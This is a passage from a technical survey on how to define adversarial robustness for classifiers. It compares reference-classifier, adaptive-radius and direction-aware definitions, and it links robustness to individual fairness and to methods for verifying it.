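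The reply is convincing only if the data distribution is the right reference. Stutz and colleagues concede that other definitions may lead to other conclusions. Suggala and colleagues discuss the case where the reference is not a Bayes classifier. The ordinary risk then moves training towards the Bayes classifier and the adversarial risk moves it towards the reference, so the trade-off returns. If the weak features are faint pixel patterns and a person sees only the strong feature, the attack changes nothing for that person. With that person as the reference, the classifier that relies on the weak features has an adversarial risk of about 95%, and the one that uses only the strong feature does better once λ exceeds about 0.05.

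Suggala and colleagues consider a Bayes-optimal reference reasonable because people usually supply both the labels and the standard of robustness. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. Both sides can accept each other's theorems but disagree about whether a pattern that predicts the label but nobody sees should count towards the true class.

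### When the old definition does no harm

Suggala and colleagues also ask when the usual definition, which lacks the condition g(x + δ) = g(x), gives the same result. Their Theorem 2 shows that minimising ordinary risk plus λ times the usual adversarial risk still yields a Bayes classifier if there is a margin, meaning that the probability of drawing an input within ε of a point of the other Bayes class is zero. If no Bayes classifier has such a margin, a sufficiently large λ yields a classifier that is not Bayes-optimal.

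They illustrate this with points spread evenly over two squares that are 2 units apart. In one square 70% of the labels are +1, and in the other 70% are −1, so no classifier can have an error rate below 30%. Robust training reached that 30% when the radius was at most 1, half the gap between the squares. The error rate rose with a larger radius and a large λ.

Whether photographs have such a margin is an empirical question. Suggala and colleagues report, citing a user study, that CIFAR-10 lacks it for L-infinity changes larger than 0.1, about three times the 8/255 used on RobustBench. They left the question open for the usual radii. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that test images from different classes in standard benchmarks are far enough apart for such a margin, and concluded that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic". It acknowledges that the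 full distribution may contain closer pairs that are too rare to appear in the test sets.

If that is right, the reply is a weaker explanation of the results on real images. Where the margin holds, the old and new definitions agree, so the definition cannot be why robust models are less accurate. Training is a more likely cause. When Wang, Ye and colleagues reduced the training perturbations for images near the decision boundary, robustness hardly changed, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. When they reduced the perturbations for the other images, robustness fell sharply.

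### What remains difficult with finite data

Theorem 1 identifies the best classifier but doesn't show how to find it. It assumes a free choice among all classifiers and complete knowledge of the distribution, and neither holds in real training. Suggala and colleagues also show that ordinary training can fail when these assumptions don't hold.

In one of their examples, only a few of many features are relevant. A linear classifier that puts the right weights on those and tiny weights on the rest has an error rate on unaltered data within 2 percentage points of the best possible. Yet an attacker can reverse its decision on at least 95% of inputs without changing the reference's class, because many tiny shifts in the irrelevant features add up.

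Unlimited data do not always solve the problem. If the irrelevant features are constant in the data, there are many Bayes classifiers. Suggala and colleagues prove that standard training by gradient descent from random weights is then very likely to produce one with an adversarial risk of at least 95%. They conclude that training specifically for robustness is still necessary, although accuracy and robustness do not conflict in principle.

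### Following the label probabilities

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, extend the idea from classes to probabilities. Many classifiers output a probability for each class, and the data distribution also has a true probability p(y|x) of each label *y* at each input *x*. The usual robust error compares the model's probabilities at the changed input with the true ones at the original:

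average over x of the largest KL( p(y|x) ‖ p_model(y|x′) ) in the ball,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. Pang and colleagues replace p(y|x) with p(y|x′), so that the model has to match the true probabilities at the changed input. They call the result the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE.

Suppose the true probability of "panda" is 0.9 at one input and 0.6 at a neighbour. A model that outputs these probabilities cannot be improved, but the usual measure gives it an error of at least 0.23 at the first input, because it compares the model's output at the neighbour with the first input's true probability of 0.9. SCORE gives it an error of 0. Pang and colleagues regard it as a paradox that the usual measure does not rate a model that outputs the true probabilities as the most robust. Under their proposal, a robust model's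 confidence should fall as the evidence weakens, even where its decision stays the same.

The obstacle is that nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate how they change from one image to the next, but the estimates were too noisy to train with. They fell back on a bound. If an ordinary distance takes the place of KL, the triangle inequality gives

SCORE ≤ usual robust error + C,

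where *C* is the average over inputs of the largest change in the true probabilities within the ball. Since *C* does not depend on the model, reducing the usual error also reduces the upper bound on SCORE. This works only up to a point. A second bound implies that SCORE cannot reach 0 unless the usual error equals *C*. In a simple simulation with C ≈ 0.12, SCORE began to rise once training had pushed the usual error below that value, because the model had become smoother than the truth. For real data *C* is unknown.

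In their experiments on images, replacing KL with a squared error in existing training methods improved the results and put their models among the best on RobustBench at the time. This supports the training method more than the definition behind it, because RobustBench counts any prediction that differs from the original label as a failure and does not measure whether a model follows the true probabilities.

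### When the true class is unmeasured, uncertain or disputed

Every definition in this family depends on the true labels of changed inputs, which are usually unavailable. Gourdeau counts this as an obvious disadvantage of exact-in-the-ball robustness. Diochnos and colleagues reply that defining robustness is different from measuring it. The older definitions can serve as approximations where the original decision is correct and the true class is constant nearby, but that does not make them the right standard.

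The difficulty of determining the true class varies by domain. A legal rule such as a voting age immediately determines the true class of any altered record. Wang, Gao and Qi describe a computer security case in which an attacker rewrites a malicious PDF file until a classifier accepts it as harmless. Opening the altered file in a virtual machine can show whether it still does damage. Stutz and colleagues could control the true class in one image dataset because they had generated its letters themselves. Photographs allow no such check, so a person has to look at them to determine their class.

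Near a decision boundary, an input may not have a single true class. Muthukumar and colleagues assume that every input has exactly one, which suits malicious files better than loan applicants, since some applicants repay while others with identical records do not. Stutz and colleagues take the more probable outcome as the true class, which gives a definite answer but one that can depend on tiny differences. If a small change in income lowers the probability of repayment from 50.1% to 49.9%, the true class changes and the decision has to change with it, although the evidence is practically the same. Pang and colleagues avoid the jump in the probabilities, but a bank that must approve or refuse each loan still has to switch from one decision to the other at some point.

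References can also conflict. A radiologist may judge a tumour benign when the biopsy finds cancer, and a change to the scan may alter the radiologist's judgement without altering the tumour. Wang, Gao and Qi define their oracle as free of noise and leave noisy oracles to later work. Diochnos and colleagues mention altered images so confusing that people with limited time might reasonably answer "I do not know". The same change of decision can then be justified under one reference and adversarial under another, and the definitions require a reference without giving a rule for choosing it.

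### Learning is impossible without assumptions about the data

Even when the true class is agreed and exactly defined, a learner may be unable to find it. Gourdeau proves that, without assumptions about the distribution, no learner can efficiently achieve exact-in-the-ball robustness for any non-trivial family of rules, even if the attacker can change only one bit. A family is trivial if it contains only one rule, or two rules that give opposite answers on every input, so that one example is enough to identify the true rule. The result first appeared in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019).

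Suppose each input has two bits and the true class is either the first bit or the second. Suppose also that the two bits are equal in all data, so only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. Both rules fit every example, and a learner that picks either makes no mistakes on such data. But an attacker can flip one bit and submit (1, 0), which is class 1 under one rule and class 0 under the other. Any answer is wrong under one of the rules, so for at least one of them the learner's robust risk is at least ½, however many examples it has seen.

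Excluding impossible inputs does not solve the learner's problem. One could exclude (1, 0) on the grounds that it never occurs and so lies outside the task's domain, where no answer can be a fault under the conditions of Muthukumar and colleagues. Gourdeau herself suggests that it may be unfair to judge a classifier on inputs that break a strict link between features. But her general proof uses a distribution in which every input can occur. The inputs on which the rules differ are just so rare that a sample of reasonable size will probably contain none.

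Gourdeau cites earlier work showing that learning is possible under the fixed-radius definition for any distribution for which a robust classifier exists. A learner can therefore reliably meet that standard, though it may be the wrong one. The learner may be unable to meet the error-region standard, which is right by construction.

Gourdeau describes the distribution in her impossibility proof as quite unnatural, and some robust learning is possible under milder ones. If flipping one bit never changes an input's probability by more than a fixed factor, a learner can robustly learn "yes if all of these bits are 1" rules from a reasonable number of examples, provided that the attacker can flip only about log *n* of the *n* bits. Against stronger attackers, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of bits the attacker can flip, even when all inputs are equally likely.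 For long enough inputs, the learner needs at least about 130,000 examples if the attacker can flip 10 bits, and at least 17 billion if the attacker can flip 20.

Asking for the labels of inputs near the training examples does not remove this exponential growth. A stronger oracle, which checks whether the classifier is right throughout a ball and returns a counterexample if it is not, does help. But if the checks cover a smaller radius than the attacker can reach, even this oracle fails for many families of rules without assumptions about the distribution. For photographs, such an oracle would need the true class of every image in the ball.

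## The view that the data should determine how much change is tolerated

For the points at 0.50 and 0.52, a radius of 0.03 was too large, but 0.01 was harmless. Chowdhury and Urner propose using the data to set the radius, so that a classifier should withstand larger changes where the classes lie farther apart.

Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, also reject a single radius, because even a perfect classifier has inputs arbitrarily close to its decision boundary. They instead weight each input's radius by how difficult that input is for the classifier. This helps compare classifiers but does not determine whether a particular change of decision was justified. Chowdhury and Urner's proposal does, because it compares the classifier with the best possible one.

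### The adaptive robust loss and the margin rate

The best possible classifier is a Bayes classifier, but there are usually many of these, which agree on the data and differ elsewhere. Chowdhury and Urner single one out. Where no data occur, it gives an input the class of the nearest region that does contain data. They call it the margin-canonical Bayes classifier. Write *b* for it, and write B_h(x) for the largest ball around *x* in which a classifier *h* gives a single output. The adaptive robust loss is

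ℓ(h, x, y) = 1 if h(x) ≠ y or if B_b(x) is not contained in B_h(x), and 0 otherwise.

A classifier must therefore be correct at *x* and keep the same output around *x* at least as far as *b* does. With the points at 0.50 and 0.52, *b* switches at 0.51. The classifier that also switches there has a loss of 0, and the one that always outputs 0 has an average loss of ½, which reverses the ranking under the fixed-radius loss. This requires no labels for inputs between the two points. Since *b* satisfies its own requirement everywhere, its adaptive loss equals its ordinary error rate, and accuracy cannot conflict with robustness in this sense.

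The accuracy lost by using a fixed radius depends on how many inputs lie near the boundary. The margin rate Φ(r) is the probability that a random input lies within *r* of a point to which *b* gives a different class. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the class changes at 0.5, then Φ(r) = 2r for small radii, so 2% of inputs lie within 0.01 of the boundary. Chowdhury and Urner prove that if Φ(r) ≤ ε, every classifier with the lowest possible robust loss at radius *r* has an ordinary error rate within ε of the best possible. In this example, minimizing robust loss at a fixed radius of 0.01 lowers accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

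The margin rate can also jump as the radius grows. For the points at 0.50 and 0.52, it is 0 up to a radius of 0.01 and 1 at any larger radius. At a radius just above 0.01, the classifiers with the lowest robust loss get one of the two points wrong. A developer who picks a single radius may therefore have no warning that it is slightly too large.

### Estimating the radius from examples

Nobody knows *b* for real data, so Chowdhury and Urner estimate its radius from labelled examples. Let ρ(x) be the distance from an example *x* to the nearest example of another class. The classifier then has to keep its decision within

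radius(x) = c · ρ(x)

of *x*, for some constant *c*. The empirical adaptive loss is the share of examples at which it fails to give the correct class throughout this ball.

With *c* at most ½, these requirements never contradict each other. If two examples of different classes are a distance *D* apart, neither can have a ρ larger than *D*. Their radii therefore add up to at most 2*cD*, which is no more than *D*, so the balls can touch but not overlap. With *c* = ⅔, the balls around examples at 0 and 1 would reach 0.67 and 0.33, and inputs between those points would need both classes. Chowdhury and Urner note that a larger *c* can still be harmless for some boundary shapes, and they used ⅔ to train the networks in their experiments.

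They use four equally common points to show why the radius should vary even when the classes are cleanly separated:

| Point | Class | Distance to the other class | Radius with c = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0.9) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (−1, 1.1) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (1, 0.9) | 0 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 1.1 | 0.55 |

A classifier that outputs 1 whenever the second coordinate is at least 1 classifies all four points correctly. But its boundary runs only 0.1 above the point (1, 0.9), although there is room for a much wider margin on that side. A second classifier puts the boundary at a height of 1 on the left and 1.45 on the right. Both have a perfect score under the fixed-radius loss with a radius of 0.1. With a radius of 0.55, the classifier with the best score gets one of the left points wrong. The adaptive loss is ¼ for the first classifier, because it fails at (1, 0.9), and 0 for the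 second.

To train with these radii, Chowdhury and Urner draw random points from each ball, give them the label of the example at the centre and add them to the training data. On one two-dimensional test pattern, this reduced a small network's error rate from 21.2% to 4.0%, while the best fixed radius reached 9.5%. On six small real datasets, including medical records and banknote measurements, the adaptive radius always had or tied for the lowest error rate, but it had the lowest adaptive loss on only two. They estimated that loss for the test patterns from ten random points per ball. Random changes are much weaker than an attack, so the experiments are better evidence about accuracy than about resistance to attackers.

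### What the consistency theorems prove

Chowdhury and Urner also prove that, even with the added points, a nearest-neighbour classifier's error rate approaches zero as the number of examples grows, provided that every input has a definite class and *c* is ½. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the class of the closest training example.

The proof divides the space into small cubes. The classifier can err on an input only if its cube contains no training example or if the input lies close to the boundary. Empty cubes become rare with more data, and the margin rate limits how often inputs lie close to the boundary. The theorem concerns ordinary accuracy, so it does not establish that the classifier reaches the adaptive radii. Chowdhury and Urner only conjecture that other learning methods behave as well.

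The number of examples the proof requires grows very fast with the number of features. Suppose 5% of inputs lie within 0.1 of the boundary. To hold each kind of error to 5% with 95% probability, the proof's formula requires about 265,000 examples for two features and about 9 × 10²¹ for ten, and even a small photograph has thousands of features. These numbers of examples are sufficient, but far fewer may be enough.

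Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, independently arrived at essentially the same reference classifier, which they call the neighborhood preserving Bayes optimal classifier. They replace the ball by a region that can have any shape. Around an input *x*, the decision has to hold at every x′ for which

distance(x, x′) < distance(x′, nearest point of the other class).

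For the point (1, 0.9), this region includes (1, −4.1), which is 5 units from that point but 5.6 and 6.1 units from the two points of the other class. The ball of radius 0.55 doesn't include (1, −4.1), so it doesn't restrict how that input is classified. The larger region seems more sensible, since moving down leads away from the other class.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that their classifier makes the same decision throughout each of these regions and is as accurate as a Bayes classifier. They also prove that no equally accurate classifier can have strictly larger regions around every input. Such a classifier can enlarge some regions only by giving up part of others.

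Their learning result allows noisy labels, unlike Chowdhury and Urner's theorem. It applies to classifiers that take a vote among the *k* nearest examples. For ordinary accuracy, *k* has to grow without limit as the number of examples *n* grows, but more slowly than *n*. For robustness in the larger regions, *k* also has to grow faster than log *n*, because the decision has to be right across a whole region. A region contains many groups of neighbours, and if *k* is small, some group will probably have a misleading majority. Some histogram classifiers, which divide the space into cells and take a vote in each, reach the best possible accuracy in the limit but never reach this robustness, so accuracy alone does not guarantee a sensible boundary in the gaps between the data.

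### Making direction count as well as distance

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's regions reach further in some directions than in others. Muthukumar and colleagues turn this idea into a score for individual changes, called Projected Displacement. They call a direction *u* unsafe at *x* if moving far enough along it changes the true class, and write g(x, u) for the distance to the first such change. The score of a perturbation δ is

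PD(x, δ) = the largest value, over all unsafe directions u, of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u),

where ⟨δ, u⟩ measures how far δ moves the input along *u*. The score is the fraction of the way to another class that the perturbation covers, in whichever unsafe direction that fraction is largest.

Suppose the only unsafe direction is (1, 0) and the class changes at a distance of 1. The change (0.5, 0) goes halfway to the boundary and scores 0.5. The change (0, 0.5) has no component in the unsafe direction and scores 0, as does (−0.5, 0), which leads away from the boundary. All three have the same L2 size, so no L2 ball can separate them.

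Muthukumar and colleagues prove that every change of the true class scores above 1. A classifier that always gives the true class therefore keeps its decision for all changes that score 1 or less, so requiring this of other classifiers cannot conflict with accuracy. A score above 1 means that the true class may have changed, but does not prove it. For example, suppose the boundary is a vertical line at distance 1 to the right. Every direction that leads partly to the right is then unsafe, including the diagonal. A move of (0, 2.5) is parallel to the line and never reaches it, but scores 1.25 because it makes progress along the diagonal.

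Computing the exact score requires knowing the true class of every input, so Muthukumar and colleagues approximate it from training data. They choose 50 representative examples of each class, treat the direction from *x* to each example of another class as unsafe, and take half the distance to that example as *g*. One example of another class at (2, 0) would produce the case above with a single unsafe direction. They halve the distance because the class must change somewhere between *x* and the other example, and the data do not show where. Because the halfway point is a guess, the approximate score lacks the exact score's guarantee.

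Projected Displacement was tested on ImageNet. The safe changes were 150 corruptions (30 kinds, such as noise, blur, compression and fog, at five strengths each) applied to 5,000 images. The unsafe changes were differences between two images of different classes, which turn one photograph into the other. Many corruptions were as large as the unsafe changes under L-infinity, so no L-infinity threshold could admit those corruptions and exclude the unsafe changes. A threshold on Projected Displacement could exclude the unsafe changes and admit most corruptions.

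So did DreamSim, a similarity measure based on neural networks and tuned on many human judgements. The two measures mostly rated the same corruptions as serious, such as severe weather effects that hide most of the picture. Projected Displacement does not need a pretrained network or human ratings, and its score grows in proportion to the change, which makes it easier to use in attacks and tests. Learned measures like DreamSim are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

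However, the test was fairly easy. It shows that the score can distinguish blur and noise from the replacement of a whole image, such as a photograph of a dog with one of a fire engine. Small changes that alter the class, such as the one brushstroke that turns a 3 into an 8, are the harder and more important case.

Muthukumar and colleagues also retested six ImageNet models from the RobustBench leaderboard, at an L-infinity radius of 16/255. When they allowed only attacks that also had a low Projected Displacement score, the best model's robust accuracy rose from 25% to 32%. Another model rose from 4% to 17% and overtook a model that had ranked above it. Some increase was to be expected because they had projected standard attacks onto a smaller set of changes. They note that attacks designed for the new score would probably lower these accuracies.

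### Class separation in image datasets

If the data are to determine the radius, the distances between classes in real datasets matter. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* measured the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

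| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training images | Smallest distance, training images | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

These figures leave out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. All the distances are more than twice the usual attack radius. The paper proves that if the classes of a distribution are at least 2*r* apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust at radius *r*. On the CIFAR-10 figures, that would allow a radius of about 0.106, more than three times the usual one.

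Conflicting or wrong labels can make the estimated radius too small. Two identical images with different labels have a ρ of 0, so no change is tolerated, and one wrong label can shrink the radii of all examples near it. Such duplicates are rare in the standard datasets. *OCCAM* (2024) found 4 among 40,000 Tiny ImageNet images, 8 among 40,000 from ImageNet, 3 among 20,000 from CIFAR-100 and none in CIFAR-10.

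### Why a gap between examples is not a gap between classes

A wide gap between observed examples means only that nobody has sampled the inputs in between. Any path from a picture of a cat to a picture of a dog must pass a point where the picture stops being a cat, and the distance between the two pictures does not determine where that point is.

With many features, the data can show a large gap between classes that actually touch. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 random numbers between 0 and 1, and its true class depends only on whether the first number exceeds 0.5. These classes touch, but two such images almost always differ by a lot in at least one number. Among 60,000 images, the chance that any two lie within an L-infinity distance of 0.9 is less than 1 in 10,000. The measured separation would therefore be above 0.9, and with c = ½ every image would get a radius of at least 0.45.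 About 90% of the images lie closer than that to the true boundary, so a classifier that is always right would have an empirical adaptive loss of around 90%.

Photographs are far more regular than random numbers, so the gaps between their classes may be real. Evidence for this must come from the images in between. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) argues from human judgement that an L2 change of 0.1 to a picture of a dog is unlikely to make it a picture of a cat. That supports small radii but not the much larger ones derived from the measured distances. With c = ½, every CIFAR-10 training image would get an L-infinity radius of at least 0.106, but the user study that Suggala and colleagues cite puts the limit for CIFAR-10 at about 0.1. The estimated radii may therefore be too large even on a standard benchmark.

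Even where the gap is real and a robust classifier exists, the data may be too sparse to learn it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs data in which the sign of the last number always gives the class, so a simple linear classifier is 100% accurate. A classifier with 100% robust accuracy also exists, but it has to compute the class from the other numbers. If there are ten of these, each with two possible values, the rule connecting them to the class could be any of 2¹⁰²⁴ functions, and a modest sample is not enough to identify the right one.

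### When the distance measure is poor

All these radii depend on a measure of distance, and distance between pixel values is a poor guide to an image's class. In *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) confirmed that the classes in standard datasets are separated, but found that images of the same class are often further apart than images of different classes. A nearest-neighbour classifier using L-infinity distance misclassified about 21% of test images in MNIST, 82% in CIFAR-10 and 95% in CIFAR-100. (Their table labels these figures as accuracy, but their text treats them as error rates, which makes sense because CIFAR-100 is harder to classify than MNIST.) They conclude that separation between classes is not enough to avoid the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

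This is a serious problem for the adaptive view, because its reference classifier gives each point between the training examples the label of its nearest neighbour. The neighbours would be close enough to be reliable if data were unlimited, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and most of its test images have a nearest neighbour of the wrong class.

Projected Displacement has a similar weakness. In one example, Muthukumar and colleagues altered only the background of a photograph and got a score of 1.4, above the limit of 1. Altering only the object scored 0.68. When they added a mask marking the object's pixels, the background change scored 0 and the object change scored 1.78. The mask added information about which part of the picture is relevant to its class, which the pixel distances lacked.

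Another remedy is to learn the distance measure. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) does so for nearest-neighbour classifiers, with a measure that can vary from place to place. It proves that a perturbation δ cannot change the decision at *x* if

2κ‖δ‖ < d_miss − d_hit,

where d_hit is the learned distance to the nearest example of the predicted class, d_miss the distance to the nearest example of any other class, and κ a limit on how fast learned distances can change. If d_hit is 0.4, d_miss is 1.0 and κ is 1, the decision holds for every change smaller than 0.3. This guarantees stability but not correctness. If the learned measure gives too little weight to a relevant feature, the classifier will hold its decision even when that feature changes the true class.

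### Sharp rules with no examples near the line

Some classes have an exact boundary that may not be apparent from the data. Suppose a postal service accepts parcels of up to 20 kg, and the only examples are an accepted parcel of 5 kg and a refused one of 45 kg. They are 40 kg apart, so with c = ½ each gets a radius of 20 kg. The classifier then has to accept everything up to 25 kg, so one that follows the postal service's rule and refuses a 21 kg parcel counts as insufficiently robust.

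A smaller *c* would help here, since any value up to ⅜ keeps the first parcel's ball below 20 kg. But no fixed value is always small enough. If the examples weigh 19.9 kg and 60 kg, *c* has to be below about 0.0025.

Whether more data would solve the problem depends on which parcels people send. If they send parcels of every weight, however rarely, examples close to 20 kg will eventually appear, and the estimated radii near the line will shrink. But if customers know the rule and nobody ever sends a parcel between 20 and 45 kg, even knowing the full distribution would not solve it. The margin-canonical Bayes classifier then places its boundary at 32.5 kg, halfway across the gap, so it would accept a 30 kg parcel, which the rule excludes.

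When a written rule defines the classes, the remedy is simple, because anyone can use the rule to label parcels of 19.99 and 20.01 kg. But those labels come from the rule, not the data, so using them means judging the classifier by the true class. Photographs have no written rule. For them, the adaptive radius is a reasonable estimate where examples are dense and the distance measure fits the task. Otherwise, it is largely a guess about inputs that nobody has labelled.

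## The view that only relevant differences between people justify different decisions

Dwork and colleagues start with a distance that measures how much two people differ in ways that matter for the task, such as deciding whether to approve a loan. This distance limits how differently a classifier may treat them. The requirement is known as individual fairness, in contrast to group fairness, which compares averages such as the approval rates of men and women.

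### Similar people, similar chances

In their framework, a classifier *M* gives each person a probability for every possible decision, and a lottery with those probabilities picks the decision. Write d(x, y) for the distance between two people and D for the distance between their probabilities. The condition is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y.

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. With only two possible decisions, the simplest choice of D is the difference between the two approval probabilities.

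Suppose a bank measures the distance between two applicants by adding 0.02 for every $1,000 of difference in income and 0.3 for every additional missed payment, and ignores gender. A woman who earns $40,000 and has never missed a payment is then 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 away from a man who earns $45,000 and has missed one. Their chances of approval can differ by at most 0.4, so if hers is 0.9, his must be at least 0.5. Two applicants who differ only in gender are at distance 0 and must have equal chances. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) applies the same condition to hiring and suggests education and job experience as the relevant features.

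Without a lottery, every approval probability is 0 or 1, so two applicants with different decisions must be at least 1 apart. A cut-off at $40,000 breaks the condition, because incomes of $39,990 and $40,010 are only 0.0004 apart. With a lottery, the bank can raise the chance of approval gradually from 0 to 1 over an income range of $50,000. The step-by-step argument that a globally robust classifier must give every input the same class fails here, since each small step may change the probability a little. But decisions then depend partly on luck, so two applicants with identical files and a 50% chance each will get different answers half the time. A bank could avoid this by applying the condition to its internal scores, but a cut-off on the score would make decisions change abruptly again.

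A classifier that gives everybody the same chance always meets the condition. Among the classifiers that meet it, Dwork and colleagues choose the one with the lowest loss for the company, which linear programming can find efficiently. The distance does not determine whom the company favours. One advertiser may aim at people with good credit and another at people with poor credit, as long as people with similar credit have similar chances of seeing the advertisement.

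### The same form as global robustness

Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, treat both properties as cases of one requirement:

d_in(x, x′) ≤ ε implies d_out(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ δ.

For images, d_in may be a distance between pixel values, and for people it measures relevant differences between them. A classifier that satisfies Dwork and colleagues' condition also satisfies this one with δ = ε.

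Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, set the two properties side by side. Leaving out a confidence threshold, their version of global robustness gives each feature i its own tolerance εᵢ. Their version of fairness applies these tolerances only to the unprotected features:

for all x and x′ that differ in a protected feature, if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every unprotected feature i, then h(x) = h(x′).

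Protected features, such as race or gender, are those that should not affect the decision. A robustness checker can therefore check fairness if its user removes the limit on how much the protected features may change.

Zhao and colleagues do this for tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees and are popular for tabular data. The trees divide all possible inputs into boxes, and everyone in a box receives the same decision. A solver looks for pairs of boxes where similar people receive different decisions. The program then computes upper and lower bounds on the share of inputs affected, which is more informative than a single counterexample. If no feature is marked as protected, the same program measures robustness.

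*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) uses interval bound propagation, a standard technique for verifying neural networks, to repair unfair ones. For each person in a chosen set, the technique computes a range for each neuron that is certain to contain its value for all similar people. Training narrows these ranges, and a solver then adjusts the last layer until all similar people provably receive the same decision. The proof covers only the chosen people and those similar to them. Ma and colleagues also found that unfairness fell by an average of about 96% on the full datasets and 93% over the whole input space, compared with 71% and 73% for the best earlier method.

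Gupta and colleagues check a classifier while it is in use. Their monitor stores past decisions and, after each new one, searches for earlier inputs that were similar but received a different output. It doesn't need access to the classifier's internals, so it also works for networks too large to verify. It reports a violation only when real cases fall close together on opposite sides of a decision boundary. Classifiers trained for robustness or fairness had fewer violations, but the monitor still found many.

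### A fact about the class or a judgement about relevance

Although the formulas match, the grounds for calling two inputs similar differ. An observer can confirm that a slightly altered photograph still shows a panda. The claim that gender is irrelevant to a loan is a moral or legal judgement that observation cannot establish, and it may hold even if gender helps to predict repayment.

Whether a change justifies a different decision also need not depend on its size in the record. If a file codes gender as 0 or 1 and counts missed payments, changing the gender and adding one missed payment have the same size under every Lp norm. A bank may have to ignore the change of gender, even if the name and title change with it, while the missed payment can justify a refusal.

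Ideally, Dwork and colleagues want the distance between two people to measure a fact, such as how similar they are in true creditworthiness. Where nobody knows the truth, they accept society's best available approximation. Their view is therefore closer to the true-class view than the contrast between fact and judgement suggests, but in practice somebody still has to decide which differences are relevant.

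Recorded outcomes may be a poor guide to that decision. Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *fAux* how past prejudice creates correlations between protected attributes and other data. Suppose a bank's staff used to refuse good applicants from one district, and a classifier learns from their decisions. The classifier can match every label and still be unfair. A defender of the true-class view can answer that the labels are wrong and the real standard is ability to repay. This answer deals with biased labels, but not with a protected attribute that does predict repayment. The most accurate classifier will use such an attribute, and individual fairness may forbid its use.

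### Which pairs of people to compare

Most practical tests avoid a complete distance and specify which pairs of applicants to compare.

| Requirement | Pair of applicants | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Only protected attributes change | Identical files except for gender | Same decision |
| Other features may change slightly | Different gender, incomes within $1,000 | Same decision |
| Monotonicity | Identical files except for more missed payments | The risk score does not fall |
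| Robust individual fairness | The same small change to two files that differ only in gender | Both decisions are correct |

Suppose a bank approves everyone with an income of at least $30,000 but first deducts $2,000 from women's incomes. At $31,000 it approves a man and refuses a woman, so it fails the first test. At $32,500 it approves both and passes the first test, but it fails the second because it refuses a woman who earns $31,500, only $1,000 less than the man.

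The second test can also find violations in a classifier that ignores gender. Without the deduction, the bank approves a man who earns $30,500 and refuses a woman who earns $29,500. The pair counts as a violation even though gender played no part. As with global robustness, such violations are inevitable if the decision boundary depends on a continuous feature.

The first test has the opposite weakness, because a classifier that never receives an applicant's gender passes automatically but, as Castiglione and colleagues note, may infer the gender from other features. Counterfactual fairness, another variant, tests the effect of changing the protected attribute together with everything it causes. This accounts for such proxies but requires a causal model of how the features influence one another, which is rarely available.

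A monotonic risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. Wurm (2026) explains in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that regulation imposes this rule in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support. One more missed payment may turn an approval into a refusal, but not the reverse. A distance cannot represent this rule, because the distance between two applicants is the same in both directions. However, monotonicity does not limit the size of the effect, so a bank can comply while refusing everyone with a single missed payment.

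Wurm proves that checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. A counterexample is easy to confirm, but no known method can quickly prove that none exists for every such network. Certifying robustness is equally hard, and the same solvers can check both properties. Developers can avoid the check by choosing a design that is monotone by construction.

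### Requiring decisions to be correct as well as equal

A bank that refuses two similar applicants who both deserve a loan treats them equally, but both decisions are wrong. Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation Effects on Accuracy and Fairness among Similar Individuals*, therefore require decisions to be both correct and equal. Under robust individual fairness, a classifier must give the correct answer for a slightly altered record and for every version of that altered record that differs only in protected attributes. Approving only one of the two applicants would also fail, because the decisions would be unequal.

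They tested seven model designs on four datasets about income, bank customers, reoffending and employment. Their attack makes the same changes to the records of two people who differ only in protected attributes, and tries to make the decisions wrong or unequal. These are the results for three of the models and the average of all seven:

| Model | Attack produced a wrong decision | Attack produced unequal decisions | Stayed correct and equal |
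|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.4% | 22.7% | 77.1% |
| AutoInt | 34.8% | 56.6% | 42.6% |
| Wide&Deep | 31.3% | 99.1% | 0.6% |
| Average of seven | 31.6% | 73.0% | 26.6% |

Wide&Deep ranked second for accuracy under attack but last for fairness. Anyone judging by the robustness score alone would have recommended a model that the attack could almost always make unfair.

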